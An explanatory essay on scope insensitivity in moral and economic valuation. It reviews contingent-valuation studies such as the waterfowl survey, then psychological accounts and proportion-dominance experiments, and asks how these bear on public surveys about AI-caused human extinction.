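# Can Insensitivity to Numbers in Moral Judgment Be Rational? Defences of Scope Insensitivity and the Case of Human Extinction from AI

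## What is scope insensitivity, and what would count as a defence of it?

Scope insensitivity is the tendency to value a good or a harm almost the same when its size changes greatly. Most of the evidence comes from surveys that ask people how much money they would give. People asked about saving a small number of animals or human lives often offer about as much as other people asked about saving ten or a hundred times as many. Textbooks usually list this as a cognitive bias. Whether it is one depends on what the answers mean and whether good reasons could support them.

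The standard example comes from *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992), which surveyed 1,205 adults in two shopping malls near Atlanta about migrating waterfowl that die after landing in uncovered ponds of waste oil. New rules would make the owners cover the ponds with wire netting, and oil companies would pass the cost on to consumers. Each shopper wrote down the most their household would agree to pay per year in higher prices. About 400 people read that the nets would prevent 2,000 deaths a year, about 400 others read 20,000, and the rest read 200,000. The mean answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in every group. Individual answers varied widely, with standard deviations between $132 and $187, so the study could have missed a modest rise, though a hundredfold rise would almost certainly have shown up.

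Economists call this kind of survey contingent valuation. They use it for goods with no market price, to estimate willingness to pay, which is the most money a person says they would give for the good. Exxon paid for the bird study after its tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in 1989. The company faced damage claims that might rest on such surveys, so it stood to benefit from evidence that people's answers barely changed with the number of birds. In a foreword to the 2010 reprint, team member Kevin Boyle writes that Exxon put no pressure on them and gave no guidance in the choice of topics. In the reprint's preface, the lead author thanks three Exxon employees for guidance on all aspects of the research. He adds that the result surprised him, because he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test.

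The sharpest criticism of the numbers comes from Carson (1997), an economist who defends such surveys. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, he objects that the data come from a quick questionnaire in a mall and that a handful of very large answers distort the means. With the extreme answers trimmed, he finds that payment does rise with the number of birds, by about $8.50 for each additional percentage point of the flock. But the predicted payment rises only from about $48 to about $64, a third more money for a hundred times the birds. Carson says that the study should probably count as evidence of insensitivity, for anyone willing to accept evidence from a mall survey.

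Each shopper, however, saw only one number and never learned that other forms existed, so none of them said that 2,000 birds are worth as much as 200,000. Someone who wrote $80 on the 2,000-bird form made no visible mistake, because there is no correct price for 2,000 birds to compare it with. Since the researchers handed out the forms at random, it is fair to infer that the same people would have written much the same sum on a different form. But this only shows how people answer one question at a time. According to Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, quantity matters more when the same person is asked about several quantities in turn, although even then people tend to treat size as one more feature of the case and do not multiply by it.

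So a defender has to choose between defending the average of many isolated answers, which is mostly what the data contain, and defending the judgment of a person who compares 2,000 birds with 200,000 and still values them nearly alike. Philosophers have more to say about the second, but the bird study contains no example of it.

### Three patterns under one name

The bird study is the usual example of valuations that hardly change as the quantity increases. The pattern also appears in a British survey, cited by Kahneman and colleagues, in which people offered only 29 per cent more for a road-safety programme that prevented three times as many non-fatal injuries. In one of the eleven experiments in *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods* (Baron and Greene, 1996), multiplying the number of human lives saved by ten had no effect on what people would pay. The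 response is not always completely flat. When the risk of death from chlorinated drinking water differed by a factor of 600 between versions of a survey, the sums people offered differed by a factor of four.

In a different pattern, people do respond to size, but as a share of some whole. In the strong form, which psychologists call proportion dominance, they prefer to save a larger share of a group even when that saves fewer people. The bird study mixes share with quantity. The researchers told every shopper that 8.5 million waterfowl use the flyway, and described the deaths as "much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent" of them. A shopper who thought in shares would have seen a small loss in all three versions and very little difference between the first two. When Kahneman and Ritov instead varied the percentage by which they told people a species in a coastal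 preserve had declined, both the importance ratings and the money offered rose with the percentage.

Embedding is the tendency to value a part about as highly as the whole that contains it. The best-known figures, which Carson reprints, come from a telephone survey by Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch. One group offered $136 on average for better environmental services, a category meant to include disaster preparedness. Another group offered $152 for disaster preparedness alone. A third offered $123 for rescue equipment and personnel, which are part of disaster preparedness. Yet when the first group divided up the money it had offered, it gave $14 to rescue equipment and personnel.

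These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Carson objects that people asked about environmental services had little reason to think of disaster preparedness, so the two groups may have priced different things. He adds that economists expect people to pay less for a good when it comes late in a list, because they have already spent money and have some of the substitutes, and he cites theoretical work implying that large drops should be normal. This effect may well explain the fall from $123 to $14. It would have to be much larger to explain another result in Kahneman and colleagues, in which people were willing to pay $85 for protection from oil spills off Alaska when they considered it alone, but only 29 cents when they allocated it from a sum for environmental protection in general.

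### What would a sensible answer look like?

To call an answer too flat one needs a standard, and the usual one is strict. On the linear benchmark, N equal lives are worth N times one life:

V(N) = N × V(1)

The reasoning behind this standard is that a death is just as great a loss to the one who dies, however many others die. By this standard, saving 200,000 birds is a hundred times as good as saving 2,000. But the shoppers' mean offers come to four cents per bird in the group asked about 2,000 birds and less than a twentieth of a cent per bird in the group asked about 200,000.

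The benchmark concerns how much the birds are worth, but a payment also depends on other things. To meet the benchmark, a household that gives $80 for 2,000 birds would have to give $8,000 for 200,000 and $800,000 for 20 million. It would run out of money long before that, and nobody thinks it irrational to stop. But a tight budget cannot easily explain why the offers level off at around $80. Kahneman and colleagues reject the budget explanation because the sums are so small.

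Economists mostly work with weaker standards. Carson argues that ordinary economic theory implies only that people will pay more for more of something they want, not how much more. Peter Diamond proposed a more demanding check, the adding-up test. Apart from the effect of having less money left, what people offer for two goods together should equal what they offer for the first plus what they would offer for the second if they already had the first. The test therefore allows the second lot of birds to be worth less than the first. Carson replies that any prediction about the size of the difference rests on strong further assumptions about people's preferences. Whitehead (2024) was still defending his side of the dispute against Desvousges and two co-authors.

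A person can therefore depart from the linear benchmark without contradicting themselves. Someone who thinks the second thousand lives matter a little less than the first thousand has made a moral claim, perhaps a bad one, but not an arithmetic error. The benchmark is a useful starting point because it is simple and because each defence can be read as a reason to depart from it, but it still has to be argued for.

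Scope insensitivity matters most when outcomes are uncertain. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose one programme will certainly save 10 people, while another has a one in a hundred chance of saving 2,000 and otherwise saves nobody. On the linear benchmark, the certain programme is worth 10 lives and the gamble is worth 0.01 × 2,000 = 20, so the gamble is twice as good. Now suppose that value flattens out, so that saving 2,000 people is only 500 times as valuable as saving one, while saving 10 is still 10 times as valuable. The gamble is then worth only 5, and the certain programme is better. Whether a small chance of an enormous disaster deserves any money at all can therefore depend on how value grows when the numbers are very large.

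### What a defence has to show

A rational reconstruction of a judgment is a set of considerations that would make the judgment correct, whether or not they caused it. Kahneman and colleagues instead offer a causal explanation. The reader pictures a single exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and the feeling this produces determines how much the reader would pay, so the number of birds has little effect. They call the general tendency extension neglect and also find it in people's memories of pain, where adding a period of milder pain to the end of an unpleasant episode made the whole episode seem less bad.

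If this explanation is right, the flat answers could still be correct, since people sometimes reach a true conclusion by a poor route. But the same mental process also leads people to neglect size when they judge painful episodes, and that is plainly a mistake, because hardly anyone believes that extra pain improves an episode. The fact that people give flat answers about birds would then be weak evidence that they have noticed some deep truth about value, so a defender needs reasons that hold up without it.

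An excuse is also different from a defence. The shoppers spent ten to twelve minutes on an unfamiliar subject, some of them sitting on a bench in the mall with a clipboard. Those conditions make a careless answer forgivable but not right, and anyone who offers them as an excuse has more or less conceded that the answer was wrong.

Three questions can be put to any proposed reconstruction.

A good defence of scope insensitivity has to predict the pattern that researchers observe. A defence that appeals to limited budgets predicts that answers will level off near the limit of what a household can spend, but in the bird study they are flat far below that limit. Baron and Greene found that their results generally did not fit this account or two other popular ones, that people treat the question as a request for a contribution and that they pay for the warm glow of taking part. A good defence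 also has to be compatible with the greater sensitivity people show once they see several quantities.

*Is its principle defensible when someone states it openly?* Kahneman and Knetsch reported that people in Toronto offered barely more money to clean every polluted lake in Ontario than to clean the lakes of one small region. (Carson, reading the values off the published graph, puts the difference at 50 per cent.) One could defend these answers on the principle that a few clean lakes satisfy the demand for clean lakes. Kahneman and colleagues remark that this would be very good news for polluters. Most of the people who gave these answers would presumably reject the principle if it were stated to them.

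*Does the defence carry over to the death of everyone?* An extinction-scale harm kills all or nearly all of the roughly eight billion people alive and prevents later generations. Some researchers fear that advanced AI systems could cause one. Eight billion is 40,000 times the largest number in the bird study, but the case also differs in kind. Someone might care little about the loss of 200,000 waterfowl because more than eight million others remain to sustain the population. No comparable human population would remain after an extinction, so a defence that implicitly relies on survivors doesn't apply.

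The kind of claim a defence rests on also matters. Take someone who would give $80 whether the nets save 2,000 birds or 200,000. They may think the larger rescue is hardly any better, which is a claim about how good an outcome is. They may think it is a hundred times better but deny that they have to pay more for it, which is a claim about duty. Or they may doubt that the nets would save 200,000 birds, which is a claim about what to believe.

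Desvousges and colleagues asked everyone in the malls who offered nothing to explain why. Some gave a reason of duty, that their household should not have to pay, and others a reason of belief, that the nets would not work. The researchers set these zeros aside as protests, along with those of people who gave a few similar replies, about 8 per cent of the sample in all. This was sensible for economists trying to measure value, but both can be good reasons for keeping one's money, and people who did name a sum may have held milder versions of them.

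The three kinds of claim also differ in how far they apply. If the larger rescue is hardly better, a government choosing between programmes should count it as hardly better too. A limit on what one household owes doesn't carry over to the government in this way. The household may stop at $80, but the government spends everyone's money and must still compare the full numbers. A claim based on doubt about whether the nets work, or whether a predicted catastrophe is real, holds only as long as the evidence leaves the question uncertain.

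## When people name a sum of money, are they measuring the good or expressing an attitude?

The simplest defence of the shoppers in the Atlanta malls is that they weren't putting a value on the birds. If nobody meant $80 as the price of 2,000 birds, or of 200,000, then writing $80 on either form was not a mistake about value. A defender must then explain what the $80 represented, and psychologists have offered two accounts.

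Kahneman and Knetsch (1992), in *Valuing public goods*, proposed that people buy moral satisfaction, the pleasant sense of having done something for a good cause. Saving 2,000 birds and saving 200,000 are both good causes, and if they give a donor much the same feeling, the donor should offer much the same amount for each. This would also explain why people in their telephone survey offered about as much for rescue equipment as for a long list of environmental services that included it.

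Kahneman and colleagues later proposed that people who name a sum are expressing an attitude, a tendency to regard something with more or less favour. A person upset by the thought of a bird soaked in oil can show it by frowning, by ticking "very important" on a questionnaire or, if the researcher asks for an answer in dollars, by writing $80.

Daniel Kahneman helped to write both papers, but their accounts lead to different defences. If people are buying a feeling, then $80 is a price, and it isn't odd to pay the same price twice for the same feeling. If they are expressing an attitude, the $80 is more like applause, which is louder when people like something better. Dividing the sum by the number of things saved would then not show how much people value each one.

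### The headline study

The main evidence for the attitude account comes from Kahneman and Ritov (1994), in *Determinants of Stated Willingness to Pay for Public Goods*. They recruited 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco science museum and showed them short headlines about public problems, most with a one-line remedy. One headline reported that pollution was making reptiles on the Mexican coast less fertile, and the remedy was a programme of hormone treatment. There were 37 issues in all, from Spanish moss to toxic spills. Each visitor answered only one kind of question about a batch of them. Some named a voluntary contribution, some rated their support for government action, and others rated the importance of the problem or the personal satisfaction they would get from contributing. (The satisfaction question covered only 19 of the issues.)

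Kahneman and Ritov then ranked the issues by the average answer to each question and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The ranking by money correlated at 0.84 with the rankings by political support and by satisfaction, and at 0.76 with the ranking by importance. By resampling their data, they estimated that a second ranking by money would correlate with the first at only 0.87. The ranking by money therefore matched the ranking by political support almost as closely as it would have matched another ranking by money.

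These strong correlations can't show whether people are measuring the good or expressing an attitude, because someone who carefully measured the value of each programme would also offer more for the important ones. They also don't favour moral satisfaction in particular, because political support correlates just as closely with the sums people offer. Giving to a cause may feel good because the cause is important, in which case the feeling is a by-product and not what people are paying for.

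Nickerson (1995), in *Does Willingness to Pay Reflect the Purchase of Moral Satisfaction?*, raised a different objection, that correlations between group averages need not hold within any individual and could be produced by a few people with unusual answers. Kahneman and Ritov reply that economists who use these surveys also work with averages. Kahneman and colleagues report a later study that answers the objection better. In sessions two weeks apart, 190 people valued five environmental goods both in dollars and on rating scales. The median correlation within individuals between the ratings and the dollar amounts was 0.51, so the link also holds within individuals, though it is much weaker than between group averages.

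More tellingly, visitors in the headline study offered more for what looks like a part than for the whole. They offered an average of $12.80 to deal with a rise in multiple myeloma, a cancer, but $17.35 when the headline limited the rise to young people. They offered $3.48 for reptiles and $4.97 for sea turtles, which are reptiles. Different visitors saw each version, and a reader could take the general myeloma headline to mean a rise mainly among the old. Still, someone pricing the whole group should offer at least as much for it as for some of its members.

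Visitors were also nearly indifferent to how much of the problem would be solved. When the headline mentioned 20 leaking waste dumps, they offered $20 to clean up all 20 and $21 to clean up four.

### From a picture to a sum

Kahneman and colleagues attribute such results to what they call valuation by prototype. The shopper pictures one exhausted bird as the typical case and evaluates the whole problem by the feeling that picture produces. To give an answer in dollars, the shopper then looks for a sum that seems to match the feeling.

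The number of birds doesn't affect any of this unless something draws attention to it. It's hard to feel much about 200,000 birds without 2,000 to compare them with. The account also explains the turtle case, since the word "reptiles" probably makes most people think of a lizard or a snake.

When people do notice quantity, they tend to add it to the feeling, whereas on the linear benchmark they should multiply the two. Suppose people care more about dolphins than about some drab species. The gap between what they offer for each species should widen as the losses grow if they multiply, and stay the same if they add. In the experiment on animals in a coastal preserve, Kahneman and Ritov found that the gap stayed almost exactly the same, both for importance ratings and for money. People seem to treat an animal's appeal and the size of the loss as separate reasons to help.

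The last step, converting the feeling into dollars, is the least reliable. Respondents have no standard for the conversion, so each invents a scale. In the headline study, differences between the issues accounted for only 4 per cent of the variation in contributions, against 16 per cent of the variation in importance ratings. Arbitrary figures also influence the answers. In another experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, researchers asked museum visitors what they would pay to save 50,000 seabirds a year from oil spills. Visitors first asked whether they would pay $5 went on to offer $20 on average, and those first asked about $400 offered $143. Raising the arbitrary figure from $5 to $400 multiplied the average offer by about seven, while a hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the offers in Atlanta by a tenth.

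### Is it the warm glow?

Economists call moral satisfaction "warm glow", a term James Andreoni popularized in his work on why people give to charity. Bishop (2018), in *Warm Glow, Good Feelings, and Contingent Valuation*, returns to Andreoni's definition and argues that critics of the surveys have misused it. In Andreoni's theory, a donor can benefit in two ways. The gift increases the total supply of the good, such as the protection of grizzly bears, and the donor may also enjoy having been the one who gave. A pure altruist cares only about the bears, a pure egoist cares only about the giving, and most people presumably care about both.

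Bishop argues that only pure egoists should give completely flat answers, because anyone who cares about the bears at all will pay something extra for more of them. This is right, but a strong warm glow could still make the extra hard to see. A shopper who gets $78 worth of satisfaction from helping at all, and who values rescuing 2,000 birds at $2 and 200,000 at $10, would offer $80 and $88, which are the real shoppers' average offers.

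Bishop's other arguments are stronger. Diamond and Hausman, two economists critical of the surveys, suggested that respondents give themselves as much good feeling as they can because a hypothetical gift costs them nothing. Bishop objects that people who had already priced the long list of environmental services put very little on disaster preparedness, though they could have had more good feelings for free. He also cites experiments in which people paid real money for goods with no moral appeal, such as restaurant vouchers, and still valued an item differently depending on whether it came alone or in a bundle. In one of them, with orange juice and stationery, the inconsistency disappeared when the goods went to charity, which is the opposite of what the good-feelings theory predicts.

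Baron and Greene's experiments provided evidence against both warm glow and the contribution account. They supported prominence, the idea that the type of good, such as human lives or clean lakes, stands out and dominates people's answers, while the quantity gets little weight. One of their studies also suggested that people think only of the good they are asked about and forget others of the same type.

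The evidence against the contribution account is also a problem for Kahneman and Ritov, who describe their respondents as donors supporting a cause. But valuation by prototype does not depend on that description. It requires only that people's answers reflect the kind of thing at stake and not the amount, and the two groups of psychologists agree on this. Moral satisfaction may add something to the sums people name, but it is a poor explanation of why those sums barely change with the amount at stake.

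### How flat are the answers usually?

The bird study is famous because its result is extreme. To compare it with others, economists use scope elasticity, the percentage change in willingness to pay for a one per cent change in the quantity of the good. An elasticity of 1 matches the linear benchmark, and 0 means that quantity makes no difference. If two groups consider quantities Q₁ and Q₂ and offer W₁ and W₂ on average, then, with ln for the natural logarithm,

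elasticity = ln(W₂ / W₁) ÷ ln(Q₂ / Q₁)

For the smallest and largest numbers of birds this gives

ln(88 / 80) ÷ ln(200,000 / 2,000) = 0.095 ÷ 4.605 ≈ 0.02

When the number of birds rose by 1 per cent, the sum people named rose by about 0.02 per cent, an elasticity of about 0.02. (Another formula, which uses the midpoints between the two quantities and the two payments, gives 0.05.) Carson's trimmed figures, $48 and $64, raise the elasticity to about 0.06. The British road-safety survey and the American drinking-water survey both give elasticities a little above 0.2.

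Whitehead (2016), in *Plausible Responsiveness To Scope In Contingent Valuation*, recommended elasticity as a supplement to the usual scope test, which checks only whether the increase in what people would pay for more of the good is statistically significant. That depends partly on sample size, so a trivial increase can pass the test in a large enough sample and a big increase can fail it in a small one.

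In the broadest count, *Do contingent valuation estimates of willingness to pay for non-use environmental goods…*, Burrows, Newman and colleagues (2017) reviewed 111 studies of environmental goods that people value partly or wholly without using them, and found that 54 per cent failed the scope test. The failure rate rose from 49 per cent up to 2001 to 59 per cent afterwards, so better survey methods had not solved the problem. They could calculate an elasticity for only 21 studies. Nine of the values were below 0.1, and only three were above 0.5.

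The oil company BP paid for the book in which this review appeared, after its Deepwater Horizon spill in the Gulf of Mexico had exposed it to the kind of damage claim that Exxon once faced. Whitehead (2024), in *Review of Contingent Valuation of Environmental Goods*, attacks the whole volume as material for BP's defence in court. He discloses that he worked for the State of Florida on a damage survey for its case against BP. He objects that the reviewers' count left out every study that asked the same person about several quantities, and that they marked one study as a failure although it passed according to its own abstract. He also argues that many of the results they called mixed were passes under particular conditions, and that they had no objective reason for suggesting elasticities of 0.2 and 0.5 as possible thresholds for an adequate response.

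The first three complaints make the figure of 54 per cent hard to rely on, but they do less to explain away the low elasticities. Whitehead's standard is very forgiving, since he treats any elasticity reliably above zero as plausible. With enough respondents, even 0.02 would qualify. Burrows and colleagues infer from the low values that warm glow is an important part of what people offer, but this doesn't follow either, because neglect of numbers and several other things would produce the same values.

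In *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) collected thirteen such explanations from the literature and tested many of them on a Norwegian survey. The 1,400 respondents read that an oil spill would hit the Lofoten islands within ten years unless the government took extra precautions, then said whether they would accept a given tax increase to prevent it. Each respondent read about one of four spill sizes. Estimated willingness to pay rose from 1,086 kroner a year for the smallest spill to 1,869 for the largest, an elasticity of 0.27 by the midpoint formula.

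The elasticity rose to 0.38 when the researchers allowed for people who gave charitable reasons for saying yes, so warm glow seemed to flatten these answers somewhat. It rose further, to 0.41, when they allowed for how likely each person thought the spill was. Allowing for income did not raise it. But a different statistical method cut the figure to 0.08, and all these results leave out a quarter of the respondents, whose reasons the researchers judged invalid. The same survey can therefore support very different views in the dispute, depending on how researchers analyse it.

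People respond more to differences in quantity when they see the quantities together. *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?* (Chung, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment at the London School of Economics in which 246 people, most of them students, watched a nine-minute tour of the Amazon rainforest, either through a headset or on a tablet. Each person then said what they would give to protect 20 per cent of the forest and 50 per cent of it. The elasticity was just under 0.6 in both the headset and tablet groups, so people offered clearly more for the larger area, but less than in proportion to its size. Half the participants knew that they might really have to pay one of the sums they named. They offered only about a fifth as much as the others, but their offers also rose by more than half when the area grew.

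### Can a flat expression of concern be rational?

The evidence fits the attitude account well enough for a defender to build on it. People have good reasons to express concern, and most ways of expressing it do not grow with the number affected. For example, a crowd would not double a minute's silence because 100 people had died rather than 50. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson developed a general theory of this kind in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). She holds that people value things in many different ways, such as love, respect and awe, and that an act is rational when it adequately expresses the attitudes its object merits. On a view like this, $80 for the birds could be a fitting gesture however many there are.

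The comparison with mourning breaks down at one point, because nets help the birds, while silence can do nothing for the dead. Suppose a shopper could spend the same $80 on nets that save 2,000 birds or on nets that save 200,000, and tossed a coin to decide. The toss would express indifference to 198,000 birds, so it would not adequately express concern for birds. Anyone who holds an expressive theory that requires adequate expression should reject the coin toss as firmly as an economist would. The theory can justify naming the same sum whatever the number of birds when a person sees only one number and has no choice to make, but not when the person is deciding whom to help.

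The attitude a sum expresses is also not always clear. Kahneman and colleagues asked some people to name sums for a series of problems and others to choose between two of them, one ecological and one a matter of public health. Of those who named different sums for the two, only 41 per cent offered more for the health problem. When people had to choose, 66 per cent of the choices went to health. The researchers suggest that a person who considers damaged coral reefs alone compares them with other ecological problems, finds them serious by that standard, and thinks of human illness only when prompted. A person might therefore name a sum sincerely and still reject it after comparing the two problems.

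The larger difficulty is that a defender who uses the attitude account to clear the shoppers of a mistake cannot also use their answers as evidence of how value grows with numbers. If $80 is a gesture, the shoppers did not undervalue the 200,000 birds, because they were not valuing them in the economist's sense. But for the same reason, their answers are not evidence that the larger rescue is hardly better than the smaller one.

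This may not be much of a loss for a private donor. Someone who gives $80 a year to a wildlife charity to express concern need not claim that the sum measures anything. But a public agency wants to use the figure to decide how much to spend. Bishop argues that agencies should count warm glow as part of the value, since people benefit from it. Perhaps they should, but that benefit goes to the people who pay, and its size doesn't show how much better off the birds are.

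Kahneman and colleagues suggest that experts and politicians first agree on dollar values for a small set of imaginary cases of environmental damage. Members of the public would then compare each new problem with those cases, while experts would account for what lay judgment tends to neglect, such as the extent of the damage and how long it will last. This respects public attitudes without asking people to do arithmetic. But someone other than the public must then decide how much the numbers should count, and will need an argument about value to do so.

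### Reading surveys about extinction

The same caution applies to surveys that ask what people would pay to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. If respondents offered about as much to prevent a disaster that kills eight million people as to prevent one that kills all eight billion, that would not show that they think the two are about equally bad. Valuation by prototype predicts similar sums whatever they think, because people may picture the same thing in both cases, such as a suffering family or a scene from a film. A picture of a typical victim also leaves out the generations who would never be born and the fact that nobody would be left.

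People could offer these similar sums even if they carefully multiplied the number of deaths by the probability of each disaster. Extinction would kill a thousand times as many people as the smaller disaster, so a respondent who thinks it a thousand times less likely should, on the linear benchmark, offer the same to prevent either, leaving aside later generations. The Norwegian results suggest that such beliefs do affect what people offer. Unless a survey about AI asks respondents how likely they think each outcome is, similar sums could reflect either doubt about extinction or indifference to its size.

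The absolute sums also mean little. Multiplying an average offer by the number of households in a country gives a large total, but the offers would probably have been several times higher or lower if the form had mentioned a different figure first. Economists who calculate what reducing AI risk is worth usually start instead from what people give up to avoid ordinary risks of death. Surveys that ask for offers are more useful for ranking risks. If people consistently put extinction from AI above or below pandemics and climate change when they see all three together, that is evidence of public concern that a government may reasonably take into account.

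A survey would have to show people the numbers side by side to find out what they think about them. It could state the probabilities, ask respondents to choose between a programme that prevents a given number of deaths and one that slightly reduces the risk of extinction, and then ask them why. Someone who still prefers the smaller programme after seeing the comparison has made a judgment about value, duty or evidence, and may have a reason for it.

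## Is the share of a problem solved a sensible guide to the good done?

Someone who prefers the smaller of two rescues might say that it solves most of one problem, while the larger solves little of another. Bartels (2006), in *Proportion Dominance*, tested this preference with an imaginary anthrax attack on two cities, where there is only enough antibiotic for one. Sending it to the first city would save 225 of the 300 people who would otherwise die there, and sending it to the second would save 230 of 920. The second choice saves five more people, but only 25 per cent of those at risk in that city, compared with 75 per cent in the first.

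Forty-four students each rated five choices of this kind, some about human lives and others about natural resources. In 48 per cent of their answers they leaned towards the larger share. Unlike the Atlanta shoppers, these students saw all the figures, so their answers show how they compared the two rescues.

### The same lives in a bigger crowd

Other experiments keep the number of lives saved fixed and change only the size of the group. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996) asked 54 students to imagine that they were officials in a small country with aid programmes to fund. Two of the programmes would bring clean water to Rwandan refugees with cholera. Each would save 4,500 lives, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students rated each programme against a road scheme and a jobs scheme, and they rated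 the one for the small camp more highly. At the end, 44 per cent said outright that it was better to save lives in the small camp, 42 per cent had no preference and 14 per cent favoured the large one.

In a second experiment, 162 students considered sending a plane with equipment that would keep 1,500 disease victims alive each day. On a scale from 0 to 8, they rated the benefit at 6.46 on average for small camps and 4.54 for large ones, although the number saved was the same. (These averages exclude students who wrongly thought the plane would save more people in a small camp.) Lowering the equipment's chance of working to 60 per cent cut the expected number saved from 1,500 a day to 900, but reduced the average rating only from 5.67 to 5.33. Camp size therefore changed the ratings more than five times as much as the loss of 40 per cent of the expected lives saved.

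A third experiment asked 165 students how many lives a year a new treatment would have to save to deserve $10 million. About two-thirds set a higher minimum when the disease killed more people. The median answers were 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 lives for one that killed 290,000. By those standards, a foundation should pay up to about $1,100 per life to fight the smaller disease but no more than $100 per life to fight the larger. When the same students ranked three treatments and were told how many lives each would save, 60 per cent ranked them strictly by the number of lives saved and only 16 per cent strictly by the share of deaths prevented.

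In *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) examined why people often give far more to rescue one known person than to prevent several anonymous deaths. In 1987, for example, Americans sent over $700,000 to the family of Jessica McClure, a toddler who had spent 58 hours trapped in a well. Jenni and Loewenstein tested four possible explanations, and the only one that held up in both studies was that a known victim makes up the whole group at risk, one out of one.

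In the first study, about half the participants thought it more important to prevent 25 traffic deaths a year if these were all the deaths at one highway interchange than if they were 25 of the 50,000 in the whole United States. Few thought the reverse. But Jenni and Loewenstein concede that the interchange programme might have seemed more effective, more believable or better value. Their second study therefore described a single project, barriers and a footbridge at a Pittsburgh intersection where two pedestrians died each year. Some participants read that these were two of four deaths at the intersection, others that they were two of 112 in the region or two of 1,700 in the state. Participants gave the project lower priority as the total number of deaths grew, although the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

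### Why a share is so persuasive

A share is easier to judge than a number. Few people know whether 230 is a lot of lives for a medical programme to save, but anyone can see that 25 per cent is a small part of a whole and that 100 per cent cannot be improved on. Bartels compares this with an ice cream experiment by Hsee and Leclerc. People who saw only one serving offered more for seven ounces in an overfilled cup than for eight ounces in an underfilled one, but people who saw both offered more for eight ounces.

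*Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested* (Erlandsson, 2021) is the largest test of this explanation. It reports ten studies with 9,187 participants, and two of the studies are about shares. Participants read about medical projects that cost $100,000 and raised each treated patient's chance of survival from 20 to 80 per cent. In the first study, people who saw a single project rated it at 79 out of 100 on average if it treated 6 of 6 patients, 73 if it treated 4 of 4, and 44 if it treated 6 of 100. When people saw 4 of 4 beside 6 of 100, the gap in ratings narrowed, and when they had to choose, 46 per cent chose the project that treated four. In the second study, which compared 4 of 5 with 6 of 100, 38 per cent chose the project that treated four.

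Comparing options side by side therefore removes much, but not all, of the preference for larger shares. The share's ease of evaluation explains why people rely on it, but doesn't show whether they should.

Other research offers a defender stronger support, because it suggests that people who favour larger shares are trying to do as much good as they can. *Perceived Utility (not Sympathy) Mediates the Proportion Dominance Effect in Helping Decisions* (Erlandsson, Björklund and Bäckström, 2014) compared cases such as helping 56 people out of 60 and 56 out of 560. In the first of its two studies, 168 students were more motivated to help, and rated the utility of helping higher, when the group was small. Erlandsson's thesis, *Underlying psychological mechanisms of helping effects*, defines perceived utility as the belief that one can do a great deal of good at a relatively small personal cost.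 In the second study, this belief statistically accounted for the extra motivation, while distress, sympathy and a sense of responsibility did not.

Erlandsson, Björklund and Bäckström also found a similar pattern in *Emotional reactions, perceived impact and perceived responsibility mediate the identifiable victim effect* (2015), where sympathy explained why people favour identified victims and perceived impact explained why they favour large shares. This counts against Jenni and Loewenstein's suggestion that the two effects may be the same. In *Choice-justifications after allocating resources in helping dilemmas* (2017), they reported that people who chose the larger share defended the choice by saying that their money would make more difference there. These people did not appeal to emotion or duty any more than others did. People may invent such reasons after choosing, but if they mean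 them, their disagreement with the linear benchmark is a factual one about how much good the money does, not one about the value of a life.

People's preference for saving a larger share depends partly on how those at risk are presented, even when the facts are the same. In *A Group Construal Account of Drop-in-the-Bucket Thinking*, Bartels and Burnett (2011) showed 30 students an animation of the people or animals at risk before they chose. Some students saw the figures move together, and others saw each figure arrive separately. The final picture and all the numbers were the same. On a scale from 0 for number to 1 for share, the average preference was 0.56 for figures that moved together and 0.34 for figures that moved separately. Bartels and Burnett conclude that share matters more to people who think of those at risk as one group than to people who see separate individuals.

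They connect this with what the philosopher Peter Unger called futility thinking and they call drop-in-the-bucket thinking, in which people feel less obliged to save a few lives when they picture those lives among an overwhelming number of others at risk. In a second experiment, with 50 students, the animations also shifted judgments about which choice was morally obligatory. The figures' movement carried no information about how many would live, so no reconstruction can justify a preference that depends on it.

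### When a larger share does mean more good

Shares can be useful clues. Many people would cross town to save $5 on a $15 calculator but not on a $125 one, although the saving is the same. A reader commenting on *It's the same five dollars*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, pointed out that a shop that is a third cheaper on one item may be a third cheaper on others. The percentage can then help a shopper estimate future savings in a way that the $5 figure alone can't.

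Charities can be judged in the same way. Suppose that one clinic cures 90 of its 100 patients and another cures 95 of 1,000. If the patients are equally ill and both clinics have enough medicine, the first has a much better method, and a donation to treat more patients will probably cure more of them there. A high share can also mean that there is enough help for the number of people in need. A little clean water sent to a huge, desperate camp might start a riot, or people might divide it so thinly that nobody gets enough. Solving a problem completely can also bring a further benefit, as when the eradication of smallpox made routine vaccination against it unnecessary.

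The most promising defence concerns harms that grow back from whatever is left. In the anthrax case, giving the antibiotic to the first city leaves 75 people there at risk, while giving it to the second leaves 690 there at risk. If the harm could spread from those left untreated, leaving 690 would seem far more dangerous than leaving 75.

But this comparison leaves out the city that gets nothing. Treating the first city leaves 75 + 920 = 995 people at risk across both cities, and treating the second leaves 690 + 300 = 990. If each untreated person causes the same amount of further harm, the option with the larger share is still slightly worse. That option is better only if a small remainder is disproportionately easy to contain. Suppose the disease is contagious, the cities are far apart, and local doctors can contain an outbreak of up to 100 cases, while a larger outbreak would kill 50 people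 in the surrounding villages. Treating the first city then saves 225 + 50 = 275 lives, while treating the second saves 230, because 690 cases are too many to contain. But Bartels's case involves inhaled anthrax, which does not pass from person to person, so the 75 or 690 people left at risk would not endanger anyone else.

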